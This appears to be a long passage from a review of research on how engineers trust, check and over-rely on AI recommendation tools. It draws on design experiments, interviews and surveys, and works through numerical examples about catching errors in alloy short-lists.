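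Knowing how a tool works doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. One participant worked out that the AI weighted every factor equally, but still scored lower than others, probably because he or she kept putting one objective first. For a real short-list, it would make more sense to give the tool the engineer's limits and priorities before it ranks the options. If the engineer then rejects its first choice, the reason is less likely to be a difference in priorities and more likely to be a fault in the tool's data or the engineer's judgment.

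### Why a third objective may have made a difference

With three objectives, people followed arbitrary suggestions about 45% of the time, not significantly different from chance. This is surprising because a third objective should make the choice harder, and people generally rely more on AI for harder tasks. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, cites four earlier studies that link harder tasks to over-reliance, including the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

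A third objective may make some choices easier, though. One of the most accurate participants in the second experiment said that when two of the measures were similar, they used the third to decide. In the first experiment, a participant who couldn't choose between a lighter bracket and a stiffer one had no third measure to consider, and may have used the AI's suggestion instead.

But the two experiments differed in more than the number of objectives. The second was run two years later with different people and different pairs of brackets, and its participants rated their knowledge of optimisation slightly higher. The larger fronts may also have put the better and worse designs further apart, which would have made those pairs easier to judge and could explain why people were as accurate with three objectives as with two.

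The result for three objectives also depends on how the researchers define a tie. They repeated the analysis, counting designs as equivalent if they were within 1% or 5% of the same front. With two objectives, people still followed arbitrary suggestions more often than chance, although the effect was smaller at 5%. With three objectives, they did so more often than chance at one threshold and less often at the other.

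Screen position also affected choices in the second experiment, where the odds that a participant chose the suggested design were about 2.2 times as high when it was on the left. A ranked list always has one candidate first, so an effect of position could easily be mistaken for trust in the ranking.

### Earlier experiments on designing with AI

Only five of the 90 people in the bracket experiments said they were working professionals, and most of the rest were students. Participants received $10 whether they chose well or badly. An older study suggests that practising engineers might behave differently. In *Daphne* (2019), Viros i Martin and Selva reported testing an AI assistant with students in pilot tests, then with nine engineers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They found that the engineers used the system very differently from the students and criticised it more harshly.

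The engineers planned satellite missions to measure soil moisture by assigning any of five instruments to any of five orbits. Each of the 25 instrument-orbit pairs could be included or left out, which gives about 34 million possible missions. The engineers looked for missions with the most scientific value at each cost. They did the task once with the full assistant, which searched for new missions in the background and criticised the ones the engineers designed, and once with a more traditional tool for exploring designs.

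The researchers scored engineers by how much of the gap they closed between a starting set of missions and the best set from a long computer search. On average, engineers closed 77% of the gap with the assistant and 32% with the traditional tool. Six of the nine engineers found part of the traditional tool hard to understand, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Engineers who asked the assistant to criticise their designs tended to do better than those who mostly took what the background search found.

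Many engineers said afterwards that they had learned less about the problem with the assistant. A test found no significant difference in learning, but it had only ten questions with two possible answers each, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Learning less would matter because the engineers said they have to justify their decisions to other people. Viros-i-Martin and Selva argue in a later paper, *A Framework to Study Human-AI Collaborative Design Space Exploration*, that understanding the options is itself an important result of the work. If a customer changes the requirements for the bracket, an engineer who only approved the tool's first choice may have to start again instead of quickly adjusting her choice, because she doesn't know why one alloy beat another.

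The experiment can't show whether the engineers relied too much on the assistant. The same model of cost and scientific value guided the background search and scored the results, so an engineer who accepted an error in the model would have lost no points.

In *When faced with increasing complexity*, Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues (2021) studied an AI tool that offered several candidates at once. Students designed drones to meet requirements that grew steadily harder. One of the hardest was to carry 15 pounds for 18 miles at 10 miles an hour, for no more than $4,000. The AI suggested several variations on the student's current design, each improving one thing, such as range or cost. The researchers compared 37 students who had the AI with 33 who didn't.

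The AI led students to kinds of drone they might not have tried by themselves. Students without it spent more of their effort adjusting component sizes. The drones designed with AI were significantly better at the three easier levels but not at the fourth, the hardest that anyone managed. Song and colleagues conclude that the AI helped less with very complex problems.

That conclusion is poorly supported for quality. The AI's advantage was 0.66 standard deviations at the third level and 0.68 at the fourth, so it didn't shrink. It probably stopped being statistically significant because fewer designs got that far. The evidence is stronger for originality, since the two groups' designs became more alike as the problems got harder. The students could also evaluate any drone on screen, so checking a suggestion took them far less effort than a salt-air test takes an engineer.

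### Why AI may help weak teams and hurt strong ones

Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021), in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, gave design teams an AI and abruptly changed the problem partway through. The AI helped weak teams before the change but made strong teams perform worse throughout. Carnegie Mellon University, in a summary of its work on truss bridges, says cognitive overload and misplaced confidence caused the harm to strong teams. Nandy and colleagues add that teams that start following the advice often stop exploring for themselves.

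A simple model with invented scores shows how the same AI could have both effects. Suppose a weak team would score 50 alone, a strong team would score 90, and the AI's designs would score 70. If each team ends up halfway between its own work and the AI's, the weak team rises to 60 and the strong team falls to 80. A strong team benefits only if it can pick out the AI's better ideas and ignore the rest.

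*Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* reports a large experiment in which AI with a suitable interface improved teams' coordination and communication. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help and found that a team's skill at answering questions didn't predict how well it used the AI. Some strong teams rejected too much good advice, and some weak ones accepted too much bad advice.

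### Choosing from a list of AI-generated drones

Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) used longer lists in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*. The participants, 127 engineering students and 29 students who flew drones as a hobby, chose the best of two, eight or 16 AI-generated drones for jobs such as watching for wildfires. The AI didn't recommend any particular drone, so the experiment tested how well people choose from a list, not whether they follow a ranking.

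People saw each set of drones as 3D pictures, as performance numbers, and as both together. They were most accurate with the numbers alone, because many preferred conventional-looking drones when they could also see pictures. In the problem with two options, 155 people chose the better but odd-looking drone from the numbers, and 55 of them switched to the conventional one when pictures were added. One participant said of an unusual drone with the best performance numbers, "I don't think it would actually work in real life".

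That may be bias or good engineering. The figures came from a simulator, and Xu and colleagues accept that people may have seen something in the pictures that the simulator left out, such as how easy a drone would be to repair. As in the bracket experiment, the researchers defined the best design by weighting their chosen measures equally. Two of the four measures were of lift, so lift counted for more than cost or flight time.

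People were less accurate with eight or 16 drones than with two, and the researchers recommend showing fewer options at once. But a longer list makes a lucky guess less likely, so accuracy would normally fall even if people judged each drone equally well. Each list length also used a different problem and different drones. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long a list should be. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds for offering several options, so that the user can pick the one that best fits her preferences, but it also warns that very long lists can overload people.

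Unlike these design experiments, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) used a current language model, although its task was in data science. People had 30 minutes to do an open-ended task with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers designed the task to invite label leakage, a mistake in which a predictive model learns from data that already contains the answer. Eleven of the 20 people submitted notebooks with this mistake, and only 15 submitted notebooks that included a trained model. Label leakage makes a model's predictions look very accurate, so a person in a hurry has little reason to suspect it.

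### From pairs to short-lists

Over-reliance seems most likely when the engineer can't tell which option is better and has no other information to judge by, when she is short of time, or when she is worse at the task than the tool. Agreement between tools may also increase it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams that started with a correct answer changed it to a wrong one 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. An engineer who asks two recommenders for an alloy should therefore check whether they use the same database before treating their agreement as extra evidence.

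Engineers seem most likely to under-rely on the tool when they have a priority that the tool has no information about, when a good design looks strange, or when they already have their own answer. In the same question-answering experiment, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to correct a wrong answer with the AI's help, but they missed 64.5% when one AI supported their wrong answer.

It is unclear how these results would apply to a list of five alloys. In the bracket experiments, the better and worse designs were far apart in the ranking, but a good recommender lists only strong candidates. Choosing between the top two alloys is therefore more like choosing between two equally good brackets, the case in which the results for two and three objectives disagreed.

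Accuracy with pairs is also a poor guide to accuracy with lists. Suppose an engineer chooses the better of two alloys 76% of the time. Given a list of five, she compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on down the list. If her mistakes are independent, she will finish with the best alloy only about 49% of the time. She would do better if she could rule out several alloys at once, and worse if the alloys were very similar.

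None of the experiments described here tested whether engineers pick the first candidate because it is first, notice one unsuitable candidate among four good ones, reject a whole list, or look for options the list left out. A better test would give practising engineers short-lists for jobs where the researchers know which alloys meet the requirements. Some lists would include an unsuitable alloy, and others would leave out the best one. The engineers could search beyond the list, and a comparison group would do the same jobs without the tool.

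## What engineers say in interviews about trusting and checking AI

Most participants in the design experiments were students, who faced no consequences for choosing a bad bracket. Interviews add the views of engineers who have to sign off on real designs. They can reveal reasons for trusting or rejecting a tool that an experimenter wouldn't think to test, but they are weaker evidence of how much engineers actually check.

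### Whom the researchers interviewed

The broadest study, *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (Edwards, Bauer and colleagues, March 2026), reports on 33 interviews at 28 organisations. Twenty are engineering or manufacturing organisations, from NASA to small makers of circuit boards, and the other eight develop AI or engineering software. Most interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, though some at conferences took only 10 to 15. The researchers deliberately included organisations that were sceptical of AI.

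In *Controlling Context*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten hardware engineers and seven software engineers at a single chip company. All 17 were heavy users who had each generated more than 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) with the company's internal AI tools in the previous 30 days. The researchers worked at Intel, and one of their tables lists problems with "Intel-specific language", so the engineers were apparently talking to colleagues about their employer's tools.

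That selection excluded engineers who found the tools too inaccurate to use, because they would not have generated half a million tokens in a month. The study was therefore very unlikely to find that inaccuracy stops people from using the tools.

Two smaller sets of interviews included people with less experience of AI. In August and September 2024, researchers interviewed eight design engineers, each with at least ten years' experience. Three had never used AI directly, and the others used it mostly for small jobs such as summarising text, so they largely described what they expected of it. Another team interviewed 11 engineers in Germany between February and April 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

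All these studies depend on what people remember and choose to tell, so they can't include errors that the engineers never noticed. Moss and colleagues came closest to actual behaviour by asking people to show a prompt they were likely to use, explain how they checked facts, and recall answers that had looked right but were wrong. Edwards and colleagues asked a more hypothetical question about whether engineers would trust AI-generated suggestions, and why.

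### What engineers check

Edwards and colleagues found that organisations doing safety-critical work treated human checking as non-negotiable. Engineers at large aerospace companies used AI to generate possible solutions, which people then had to validate, as with the bracket.

An engineer can comply with a rule that a person must check the output by spending four hours on an alloy or by reading the list for a minute. Some of the assurances came from companies that sell the tools. A leader at PTC, which makes design software, said that engineers still make the final decision, and an executive at AllSpice, which sells tools for reviewing circuit designs, said that customers don't rely completely on its tool. Vendors see only part of what their customers do, and they have a commercial interest in leaving responsibility with those customers.

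The more specific accounts describe checking the AI's output against evidence from another source. Several people wanted to test AI on cases where they already knew the right answer. AllSpice's software compares circuit designs with manufacturers' data sheets as a first pass before engineers review the designs. The chip engineers often asked for one small piece of code and tested it before asking for the next. One said the tool did well with 10 to 20 lines but could go wrong when given 100.

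Splitting up the work was the most common way of dealing with problems in Moss and colleagues' interviews, with 13 mentions. Looking over the output had five, searching independently had two, and having the team check had one. (These are probably counts of mentions, not people, since the same tables record 18 mentions of meeting summaries from 17 interviewees.)

An engineer could split up the bracket problem by asking the tool to apply one constraint at a time and show which alloys each one removes. If the temperature limit removes an alloy she has used for years, she can look up its rating to check for an error she would not see in a finished list of five.

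Interior designers also choose materials, though a bad choice usually has less serious consequences than in engineering. For *Refining Research Questions for AI-Assisted Knowledge Retrieval in Interior Design*, Tseng and Lee (2026) interviewed three designers with 15 to 20 years' experience. All three valued AI for finding ideas quickly, but they insisted on handling a physical sample before deciding. They also relied on people they trusted, such as suppliers, senior colleagues and craftsmen. Two wanted records of materials that had failed, because online sources mostly show successes.

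All three designers had also found that online information didn't match local stock or delivery times. Three people are too few to show how common this is, but a NASA engineer told Edwards and colleagues about a similar problem. Most suppliers have no interface that lets software look up their components, so a tool may recommend a component that nobody can deliver in time.

Neither Edwards and colleagues nor Moss and colleagues report an engineer looking for better options that a tool had left out. The interior designers came closest by asking suppliers and craftsmen, who can suggest materials that aren't on the list.

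### Why the chip engineers worried more about context than accuracy

The engineers interviewed by Moss and colleagues were more troubled by answers that didn't fit their situation than by inaccuracy. The tools gave general advice when the engineers wanted a specific solution, misunderstood company terms, or used the wrong part of a document. The engineers responded by rewording their requests, supplying documents and examples, and giving the tool a role. Moss and colleagues had expected accuracy to be the main concern, but although seven of the 17 engineers had opinions about it, none considered it a reason not to use the tools.

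But some of these context problems were also errors. The most common complaint, with 11 reports, was that the tools misread tables and the structure of documents. A tool might answer from the cell next to the right one, or from a footnote instead of the main text. A materials tool that did this could give one alloy's strength as another's. So although the engineers interviewed didn't see inaccuracy as their main problem, that doesn't mean the tools were accurate.

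The engineers' tasks may also explain why they were so relaxed. They mentioned summarising meetings and looking things up most often, followed by writing code. A mistake in a meeting summary usually does much less harm than a bad alloy.

The tools had been available for only about six months, and language models have improved a great deal since, so some failings, such as miscounting the bits in a binary number, may have disappeared. Missing context is harder to fix by improving the model, because even an excellent model can't account for months parked in humid air if nobody mentions them.

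The engineers interviewed by Edwards and colleagues widely described the lack of engineering-grade standards for AI reliability as a barrier to using AI, which seems to contradict what Moss and colleagues heard at the chip company. The difference makes sense because Moss and colleagues asked enthusiastic users about everyday tasks in a field with extensive testing, while many of the people Edwards and colleagues interviewed were considering work where an error could destroy a spacecraft or injure someone.

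### When an engineer relies on later checks

Moss and colleagues attribute the chip engineers' lack of concern to later checks. Engineers review each other's code, and unit tests check whether small pieces of it work. According to earlier work the paper cites, verification and validation take more than half of the development effort in chip design. The engineers expected these checks to catch the AI's errors as well as human ones.

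Some of the people Edwards and colleagues interviewed took the same view. An engineering manager at a defence contractor said his company used the same checkpoints for AI decisions as for human ones. A NASA engineer saw no reason to abandon the agency's existing design reviews, but thought the agency might need more frequent human reviews as development gets faster.

Relying on a later check can be sensible. Take the earlier example of an 8% error rate and a €400 check that finds 90% of errors, and suppose that a bad alloy costs €30,000 if nobody finds it but only €3,000 if the design review does. If the review finds a share r of the errors that reach it, her own check saves, on average:

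0.08 × 0.9 × [30,000 × (1 − r) + 3,000 × r]

If the review finds 80% of errors, her check saves about €605 and is worth making. If it finds 95%, her check saves about €313 and isn't worth making. The break-even point is about 91%, so she can reasonably skip her check if the review finds more than that.

The danger is that the reviewer may be relying on her in the same way. The table uses invented detection rates to show how many bad alloys would get through in 1,000 jobs if 80 of them start with one.

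| | Engineer finds | Reviewer finds | Bad alloys that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check carefully | 90% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Engineer checks, with no review | 90% | (none) | 8 |
| Engineer leaves it to the reviewer | 0% | 80% | 16 |
| Each leaves it to the other | 0% | 30% | 56 |

Two people who each rely on the other let through seven times as many bad alloys as one careful engineer working alone, even though their company nominally has two checks instead of one.

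Later reviewers are even less likely than the engineer to notice options missing from the list, because they may see only the alloy she approved.

A review that worked well before the company adopted AI may also get worse as the number of designs grows. Suppose reviewers have ten hours a week for ten designs, or an hour each. If it takes 20 minutes on average to find an error, the search formula from Lijo's model gives them a 95% chance of finding one within the hour. If AI triples the number of designs, each gets 20 minutes and the chance falls to 63%. If 8% of designs contain errors, the number of faulty designs that get through rises from about one every 25 weeks to almost one a week.

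In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) describe it as a known problem in software that AI can produce code faster than people can review it. In March and April 2026, they interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including defence, driver assistance and aviation. One called AI a "genius junior engineer" that needed constant validation. From the interviews, they hypothesised that an organisation's safeguards should match how much authority it gives the AI, because too few create risk and too many create needless work. They leave testing this to later studies.

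AI can also make later checks less independent. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes language models that write tests for chip designs and help find and repair faults. If a model makes the same mistake about the specification in both the design and the test, the faulty design will pass. Suppose a test normally finds 90% of errors. If half of all errors come from mistakes that the test shares, it will find only 45% of the total.

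A company could plant errors to test whether its later checks justify this reliance. It would add known unsuitable alloys to some short-lists, count the ones that reviewers find at each stage, and remove any that remain before anyone makes a part. If reviewers found all of 31 planted errors, the company could be 95% confident that they find at least about 91% of errors of that kind. It could also record the stage at which people find each real error, and whether they spend less time checking when they know someone else will check later.

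Asking people separately who is responsible for each check would take less work. If the engineer says that the reviewer checks for corrosion, the reviewer says that the laboratory does, and the laboratory says that it tests only what the engineer requests, the company has found a check that no one takes responsibility for.

The interviews contain almost no evidence about whether the engineers' reliance on AI was well calibrated. Moss and colleagues don't report how many AI errors the chip company's checks caught or missed. The best sign of good calibration is that the engineers generally avoided asking AI for whole applications, because large amounts of code would have made their usual reviews and tests less effective.

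Eight of the 17 engineers doubted that a novice would be good at spotting inaccurate output, so a reviewer may be wrong to assume that a designer who is new to the job has already checked it. Moss and colleagues warn companies not to let code reviews and testing decline as more people use AI.

### What makes engineers trust a tool

Existing design reviews give engineers a reason to trust the finished design, but not necessarily the tool. A chip engineer may think the tool is often wrong and still use it every day, because she expects to catch its errors before they cause problems. Her heavy use is therefore weak evidence of how reliable she thinks it is.

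Edwards and colleagues report that trust in the tool itself came mainly from a record of good results. NASA engineers said they would trust AI more if it did well on established benchmark tasks, including those the agency gives to new engineers. An engineer at Autodesk, which makes design software, said companies have to measure a tool's accuracy before they use it.

An AI tool's good track record is only as useful as the answers it was checked against. An engineer at a large firm advised against training AI on expert designs, because one of the firm's best engineers "was making a lot of stuff up". If a firm tests a recommender against alloys that its engineers chose in a hurry, a high score may only show that the tool makes the same compromises.

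Some organisations interview experienced staff before they retire so that AI tools can use what they know. A NASA engineer pointed out that this knowledge can go out of date. For example, a tool that has recommended the right adhesive for years may keep recommending it after a better one becomes available.

For some jobs, nobody can build up a long enough record. An architect of driver-assistance systems told Bosch and colleagues that he aimed for a failure rate of one in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure. That is about 34,000 years of continuous driving for one car, or more than three years for 10,000 cars. Engineers in such fields have to rely on other measures, like testing each component and limiting what the AI can affect.

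Other engineers have too few similar cases. Some of the German engineers worked on custom machines, where every project is different. They said that AI needs standard processes and data from machines already in operation, and a new machine has no such data. An engineer who designs one-off brackets has the same difficulty, because she may learn little about the next bracket from success with the last ten.

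Users sometimes trust a tool without a long track record if they can inspect the evidence behind its results. One customer of Cyvl, a company that uses AI to inspect roads, hesitated to adopt its tool but changed its mind after learning that it could download the underlying data and check the results in its own software. Being able to check the results is a better reason for trust than a persuasive explanation, because the customer could have found out if they were wrong.

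Many engineers also wanted the same input to give the same output every time. An engineer at a defence robotics company said that with conventional software he could replay a failure and find the line of code that caused it. An AI assistant at Autodesk takes safety information from a knowledge graph so that it retrieves the same data in the same way each time. This consistency makes errors easier to trace and correct, but it doesn't make them less likely.

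Colleagues and managers also influence whether engineers use AI. More than 6,000 people had signed up for NASA's internal chatbot, and the agency appointed "AI champions" to help others use it. An engineer there said that companies are much more likely to adopt AI if the chief executive uses it. A chief executive's example may explain why people start using a tool, but it isn't evidence that the tool chooses good alloys. A champion who can tell colleagues which properties the tool often gets wrong is more useful.

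### What makes engineers stop using a tool

One leader interviewed by Edwards and colleagues divided users into three groups: enthusiasts who expect AI to work for everything, sceptics who give up after it fails once, and pragmatists who learn where it is useful. Similar descriptions came up repeatedly in the interviews, although the researchers don't report how many people belonged to each group.

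Losing confidence in a tool after a single failure can be reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks a new tool is equally likely to be wrong 2% of the time or 20% of the time. If it fails the first time she uses it, the chance that its error rate is 20% rises from 50% to 91%. That is a good reason to check its next results carefully, but not necessarily to stop using it.

If she stops, she won't find out whether she was just unlucky. Trying the tool on a few past brackets would give her more evidence without putting a new part at risk.

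Others gave up on AI tools because correcting the output took too long. An engineer at a robotics start-up didn't use an AI coding assistant because he felt he ended up rewriting its code. That may be a sound judgment about time and effort, even if the assistant is often right. Similarly, an engineer may abandon a recommender that lists good alloys if she has to convert its units and look up every supplier herself.

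The chip engineers tended to stop using the tools for particular tasks rather than abandon them entirely. Moss and colleagues recorded two mentions of asking the AI to write a script instead of giving an answer directly. An engineer who doubts the AI's arithmetic can test the script on a calculation she has already done, then use it for others. Giving up only the unreliable functions requires the specific trust that Lee and See recommend.

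Some engineers can't use an AI tool even if they trust it. Defence companies often have to keep designs on isolated computers, which rules out AI services that run in the cloud. An employee of one defence start-up said the company did not allow ChatGPT for its work. Five of the eight experienced design engineers interviewed in 2024 also raised concerns about intellectual property. A company that counts everyone who doesn't use its recommender as distrustful will include people who were never allowed to try it.

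### What people did when researchers watched

Brillowski, Gries and colleagues (2022), in *User Centered Design and Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence based Process Recommender*, observed people using planning tools instead of relying on their memories. The tools helped them plan how to make parts from fibre-reinforced composites, such as a propeller. The 17 participants, who were 28 years old on average, knew a lot about composites but had little experience of planning production. They thought aloud as they used three tools, in random order, with four increasingly difficult tasks for each:

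- a spreadsheet, in which they did the planning themselves
- a recommender, which suggested a technology for each step, rated it with a kind of traffic light, and let the user choose
- an optimiser, which produced the whole plan automatically

| | Spreadsheet | Recommender | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average planning time | 9 min 41 s | 2 min 12 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Inconsistent or unworkable plans | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
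| Average trust, from 1 to 6 | 3.80 | 4.94 | 4.67 |

The optimiser saved 36 seconds compared with the recommender, but more than half of the plans made with it were inconsistent or unworkable. Brillowski and colleagues conclude that people questioned automated results less often. One participant said, "I don't even have to think for myself, it's just optimised".

In the faulty cases, people had often entered the right information but forgotten to press the "optimise" button, and then they didn't check the result. A better interface might have prevented many of these errors. The experiment shows that people with good technical knowledge can accept an unworkable plan without looking at it closely, but it doesn't show that they would have accepted bad advice from a working optimiser.

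The recommender's users had to make a decision at every step, which may be why they noticed problems that the optimiser's users missed. A materials tool could similarly require the engineer to confirm each constraint before it ranks the alloys. But practising engineers may behave differently from these participants, who weren't responsible for a product and had little planning experience.

The trust ratings barely reflected the problem. On average, people rated the optimiser only 0.27 points lower than the recommender on the six-point scale. They rated it higher than the spreadsheet, although all 17 had produced workable plans with the spreadsheet.

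## What surveys report, and how stated trust differs from behaviour

Most engineers who answer surveys about AI say they use it, and few say they fully trust it. Researchers can survey far more engineers than they can interview, but the questions are usually about AI in general, so the answers are only indirect evidence about tools that short-list alloys.

### The 2026 survey of US engineers

Omni Calculator surveyed about 400 engineers and engineering students for *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026). The company publishes online calculators and recommends them on the page that reports the survey, so it gains if engineers doubt AI's arithmetic. Respondents answered online in January and February 2026 and described themselves as engineers or students, according to Buntz's *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI* (2026). The figures below cover only the 347 respondents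 (86%) who used AI.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do you trust AI results? | Only with verification 88.8%, without hesitation 5.8%, not at all 5.5% |
| How do you verify them? | Quick calculation by hand 52.4%, manual or textbook 29.4%, accept them if the reasoning looks correct 13.8% |
| What do you try first for a technical maths problem? | AI 40.9%, engineering calculator or manual 39.8%, own script 13.5% |
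| What are the benefits? (up to three answers) | Saves time 71%, improves accuracy 9% |

In Omni Calculator's survey, 89% said they trusted results only with verification. Omni Calculator summarises this as 89% who "verify every result", but the answer doesn't show how often they check. About 48 people said they accept a result if its reasoning looks correct, while only 20 trusted results without hesitation. So at least 28 people had reservations about AI but would accept an answer because its steps looked right. Perhaps they count reading the steps as verification.

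The 9% figure may understate how many respondents think AI improves accuracy, because they could choose only three benefits. When asked directly, 93.4% said AI had saved them time, although only 71% had picked time as a benefit.

The share who trust AI without hesitation, 6%, may not be unusually low. Omni Calculator's *1 in 3 Americans Received Wrong Calculation Results Using AI* (2026) reports that 21% of users trusted AI completely, while its *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026) reports that only 4% of workers completely trusted it with important tasks. The wording and respondents differed, so the three figures don't show whether engineers are more sceptical than other people. Reported figures can differ even for a single survey. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives both 29% and 33% as the share of software developers who trusted AI's accuracy in 2025.

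"Use" is also a vague term, since it covers different frequencies and tasks. In the Engineering Management Institute's *The Present & Future of Work in Engineering & Architecture* (2026), 88% of more than 300 professionals used AI at work, but only 21% used it daily. In the Omni Calculator survey, 137 of the 347 AI users (39%) used AI to generate designs or concepts, the task closest to short-listing.

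### Aerospace and defence

Molex, a maker of electrical connectors, paid for a larger survey for its report *The State of Design Engineering in Aerospace and Defense* (2025). In June and July 2025, 1,021 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany answered questions. Of these, 52% were design engineers and the rest were managers or executives responsible for design teams, although Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *The promise and perils of adopting artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes them all as design engineers.

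Molex asked about use and concerns, but not about trust in the output. Nearly all respondents (98%) expected AI-assisted design to benefit the industry, and 37% thought it could help with choosing alternative parts and materials. Among design engineers whose companies had approved no AI tools, 79% used AI tools anyway. The table shows how concerned design engineers were about using AI in their work.

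| | Use AI frequently | Use AI occasionally | Never use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant concerns | 43% | 17% | 14% |
| Minor concerns | 38% | 63% | 68% |
| No concerns | 19% | 20% | 18% |

In Molex's survey, about 80% of engineers in every usage group have some concern about AI, but frequent users have more serious concerns. Molex's conclusion that concerns grow with use therefore holds only for how serious they are. Frequent users may have seen more errors, or they may use AI for riskier work. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that many engineers with serious concerns about AI use it often.

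Engineers had similar doubts about older design software. In *It's the Journey Not the Destination*, Vincalek, Walton and Evans (2020) surveyed 23 engineers, students and managers, including some of their own contacts, about genetic algorithms. These algorithms generate many designs, keep the best, combine and alter them, and repeat. Of the 18 people who answered the question about trust, 13 doubted the algorithms' designs and three trusted them outright. About nine of the 13 doubters still thought an algorithm could help them. One of the three who trusted the designs said the results are "usually overchecked", so that person's trust may have depended as much on the checks as on the algorithm.

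### Why people use tools they don't trust

Engineers can use a tool often but trust it little, because it can save time even if they check everything it produces. In the earlier example, the tool cut the work on a bracket from 16 hours to 9, including a full check of the chosen alloy. When a list contains no usable alloy, the engineer has to spend another 12 hours searching. The tool therefore saves time on average as long as fewer than 58% (7/12) of its lists fail. An engineer who thinks half the lists are useless can truthfully say that she doesn't trust the tool and that it saves her an average of an hour per bracket, provided she can tell which lists are useless.

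People may also rely on a tool because nothing else is available. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

### What "I always check" leaves out

Professionals who distrust AI don't always check its output. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 software developers for its 2026 State of Code survey and found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before adding it to a project. Because 52% sometimes skipped verification and only 4% fully trusted the code, at least 48% of the developers had some distrust of AI code but sometimes used it unchecked.

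An engineer who checks every result may still find few errors. Suppose the load puts a stress of 250 MPa on a bracket, and the tool lists an alloy with a yield strength of 320 MPa when the true figure is 230. The engineer divides 320 by 250 by hand, gets a safety factor of 1.28 and approves the alloy. Her arithmetic is right, but the bracket will bend permanently. A colleague who looks the alloy up in a handbook finds the true strength and rejects it. Neither check would show whether the alloy cracks in salt air.

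Two engineers who both check every job would tick the same box on a questionnaire, even if one's checks find far more errors. If the tool's first choice of alloy is wrong in eight jobs out of 100, engineers whose checks find 90% of errors would let through an average of 0.8 bad alloys per 100 jobs, compared with 6.4 for engineers whose checks find 20%.

Some people doubt their ability to check an AI's work on hard problems. In a pilot study outside engineering, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 68% of participants thought they could verify the AI's answers to difficult problems, and 59% thought so for complex ones. Participants were rating their own ability, so the share who would have found an error could be lower.

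People can also change AI output without checking it. In *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026), a survey of 280 students in Milan, 65% said they didn't trust AI's output and 85% said they systematically modified it to suit their needs. An engineer can likewise change the thickness of a bracket without checking whether the alloy is suitable.

Engineers also know that they are supposed to check, which may lead some of them to overstate how often they do.

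### Checking the answer but asking the AI first

Reliance also includes where people look for answers. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries for *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026). Most said they would not be comfortable putting AI-generated code into production without human review. But about half said they often or very often gave AI priority over other resources, such as documentation or discussions with colleagues. Senior practitioners did so less often. One participant said that if the AI were unavailable, they would simply wait until it came back.

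The researchers wanted to explore the range of people's experiences, so they don't offer these figures as estimates for the whole profession. Some of the questions are also hard to interpret. For example, the researchers asked how often people had ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted AI to complete their tasks, which combines at least two behaviours.

The distinction is still useful for short-lists. An engineer who always starts with the tool and then thoroughly tests all five alloys it lists is careful about inclusion errors. But if she no longer asks her supplier what he would use, she has lost one of the few ways to discover an omission. Asking her how often she checks the output would not reveal this.

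### Four things that researchers measure

Studies of "trust in AI" may measure any of four quantities. The examples below describe one imaginary engineer who used the tool for 20 brackets. The tool's first choice was suitable for 17 of them.

| Quantity | How researchers measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Ratings on a questionnaire | She gives the tool 5 out of 7 |
| Intended reliance | Questions about what she would do | She says she would normally use its first choice |
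| Observed acceptance | Records of what she chose | She approved the first choice 18 times |
| Error detection | Comparison of her choices with the right answers | She rejected one of the three unsuitable alloys |

She looks like a satisfied and fairly consistent user in the first three rows. The fourth row shows that she approved two bad alloys. Since she rejected only two first choices in all, she also rejected a good one.

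*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) lists the three statements in a typical trust scale: "I could trust the AI tool", "I was confident in the AI tool" and "The AI tool was reliable". People rate their agreement from 1 to 7. The statements cover the tool as a whole, so an engineer who trusts its strength figures but not its corrosion ratings has to average the two judgements.

According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, scores on this scale changed when researchers varied a system's trustworthiness, and they predicted people's intention to rely on it. The review adds that a high or low score can't establish good judgment. People's actions may also differ from their intentions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's nor the human's advice changed their behaviour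 when their choices carried incentives.

Some researchers are careful not to infer behaviour from trust ratings. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people tried a system that helps with reviews of scientific literature, and 35% reported high trust in its output without additional human checking. The researchers decline to conclude that these people would skip checks, because "additional" might have meant checks beyond those the system already required.

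Measures of behaviour also have problems. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether the AI was right. The review also found that researchers define over-reliance differently. Suppose an engineer favours an unsuitable alloy, the tool recommends the same one, and she approves it. She over-relied on the tool under the traditional definition, which ten of the experiments used. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' definition, which excludes this case because the tool didn't change her mind. Two experiments could therefore report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour.

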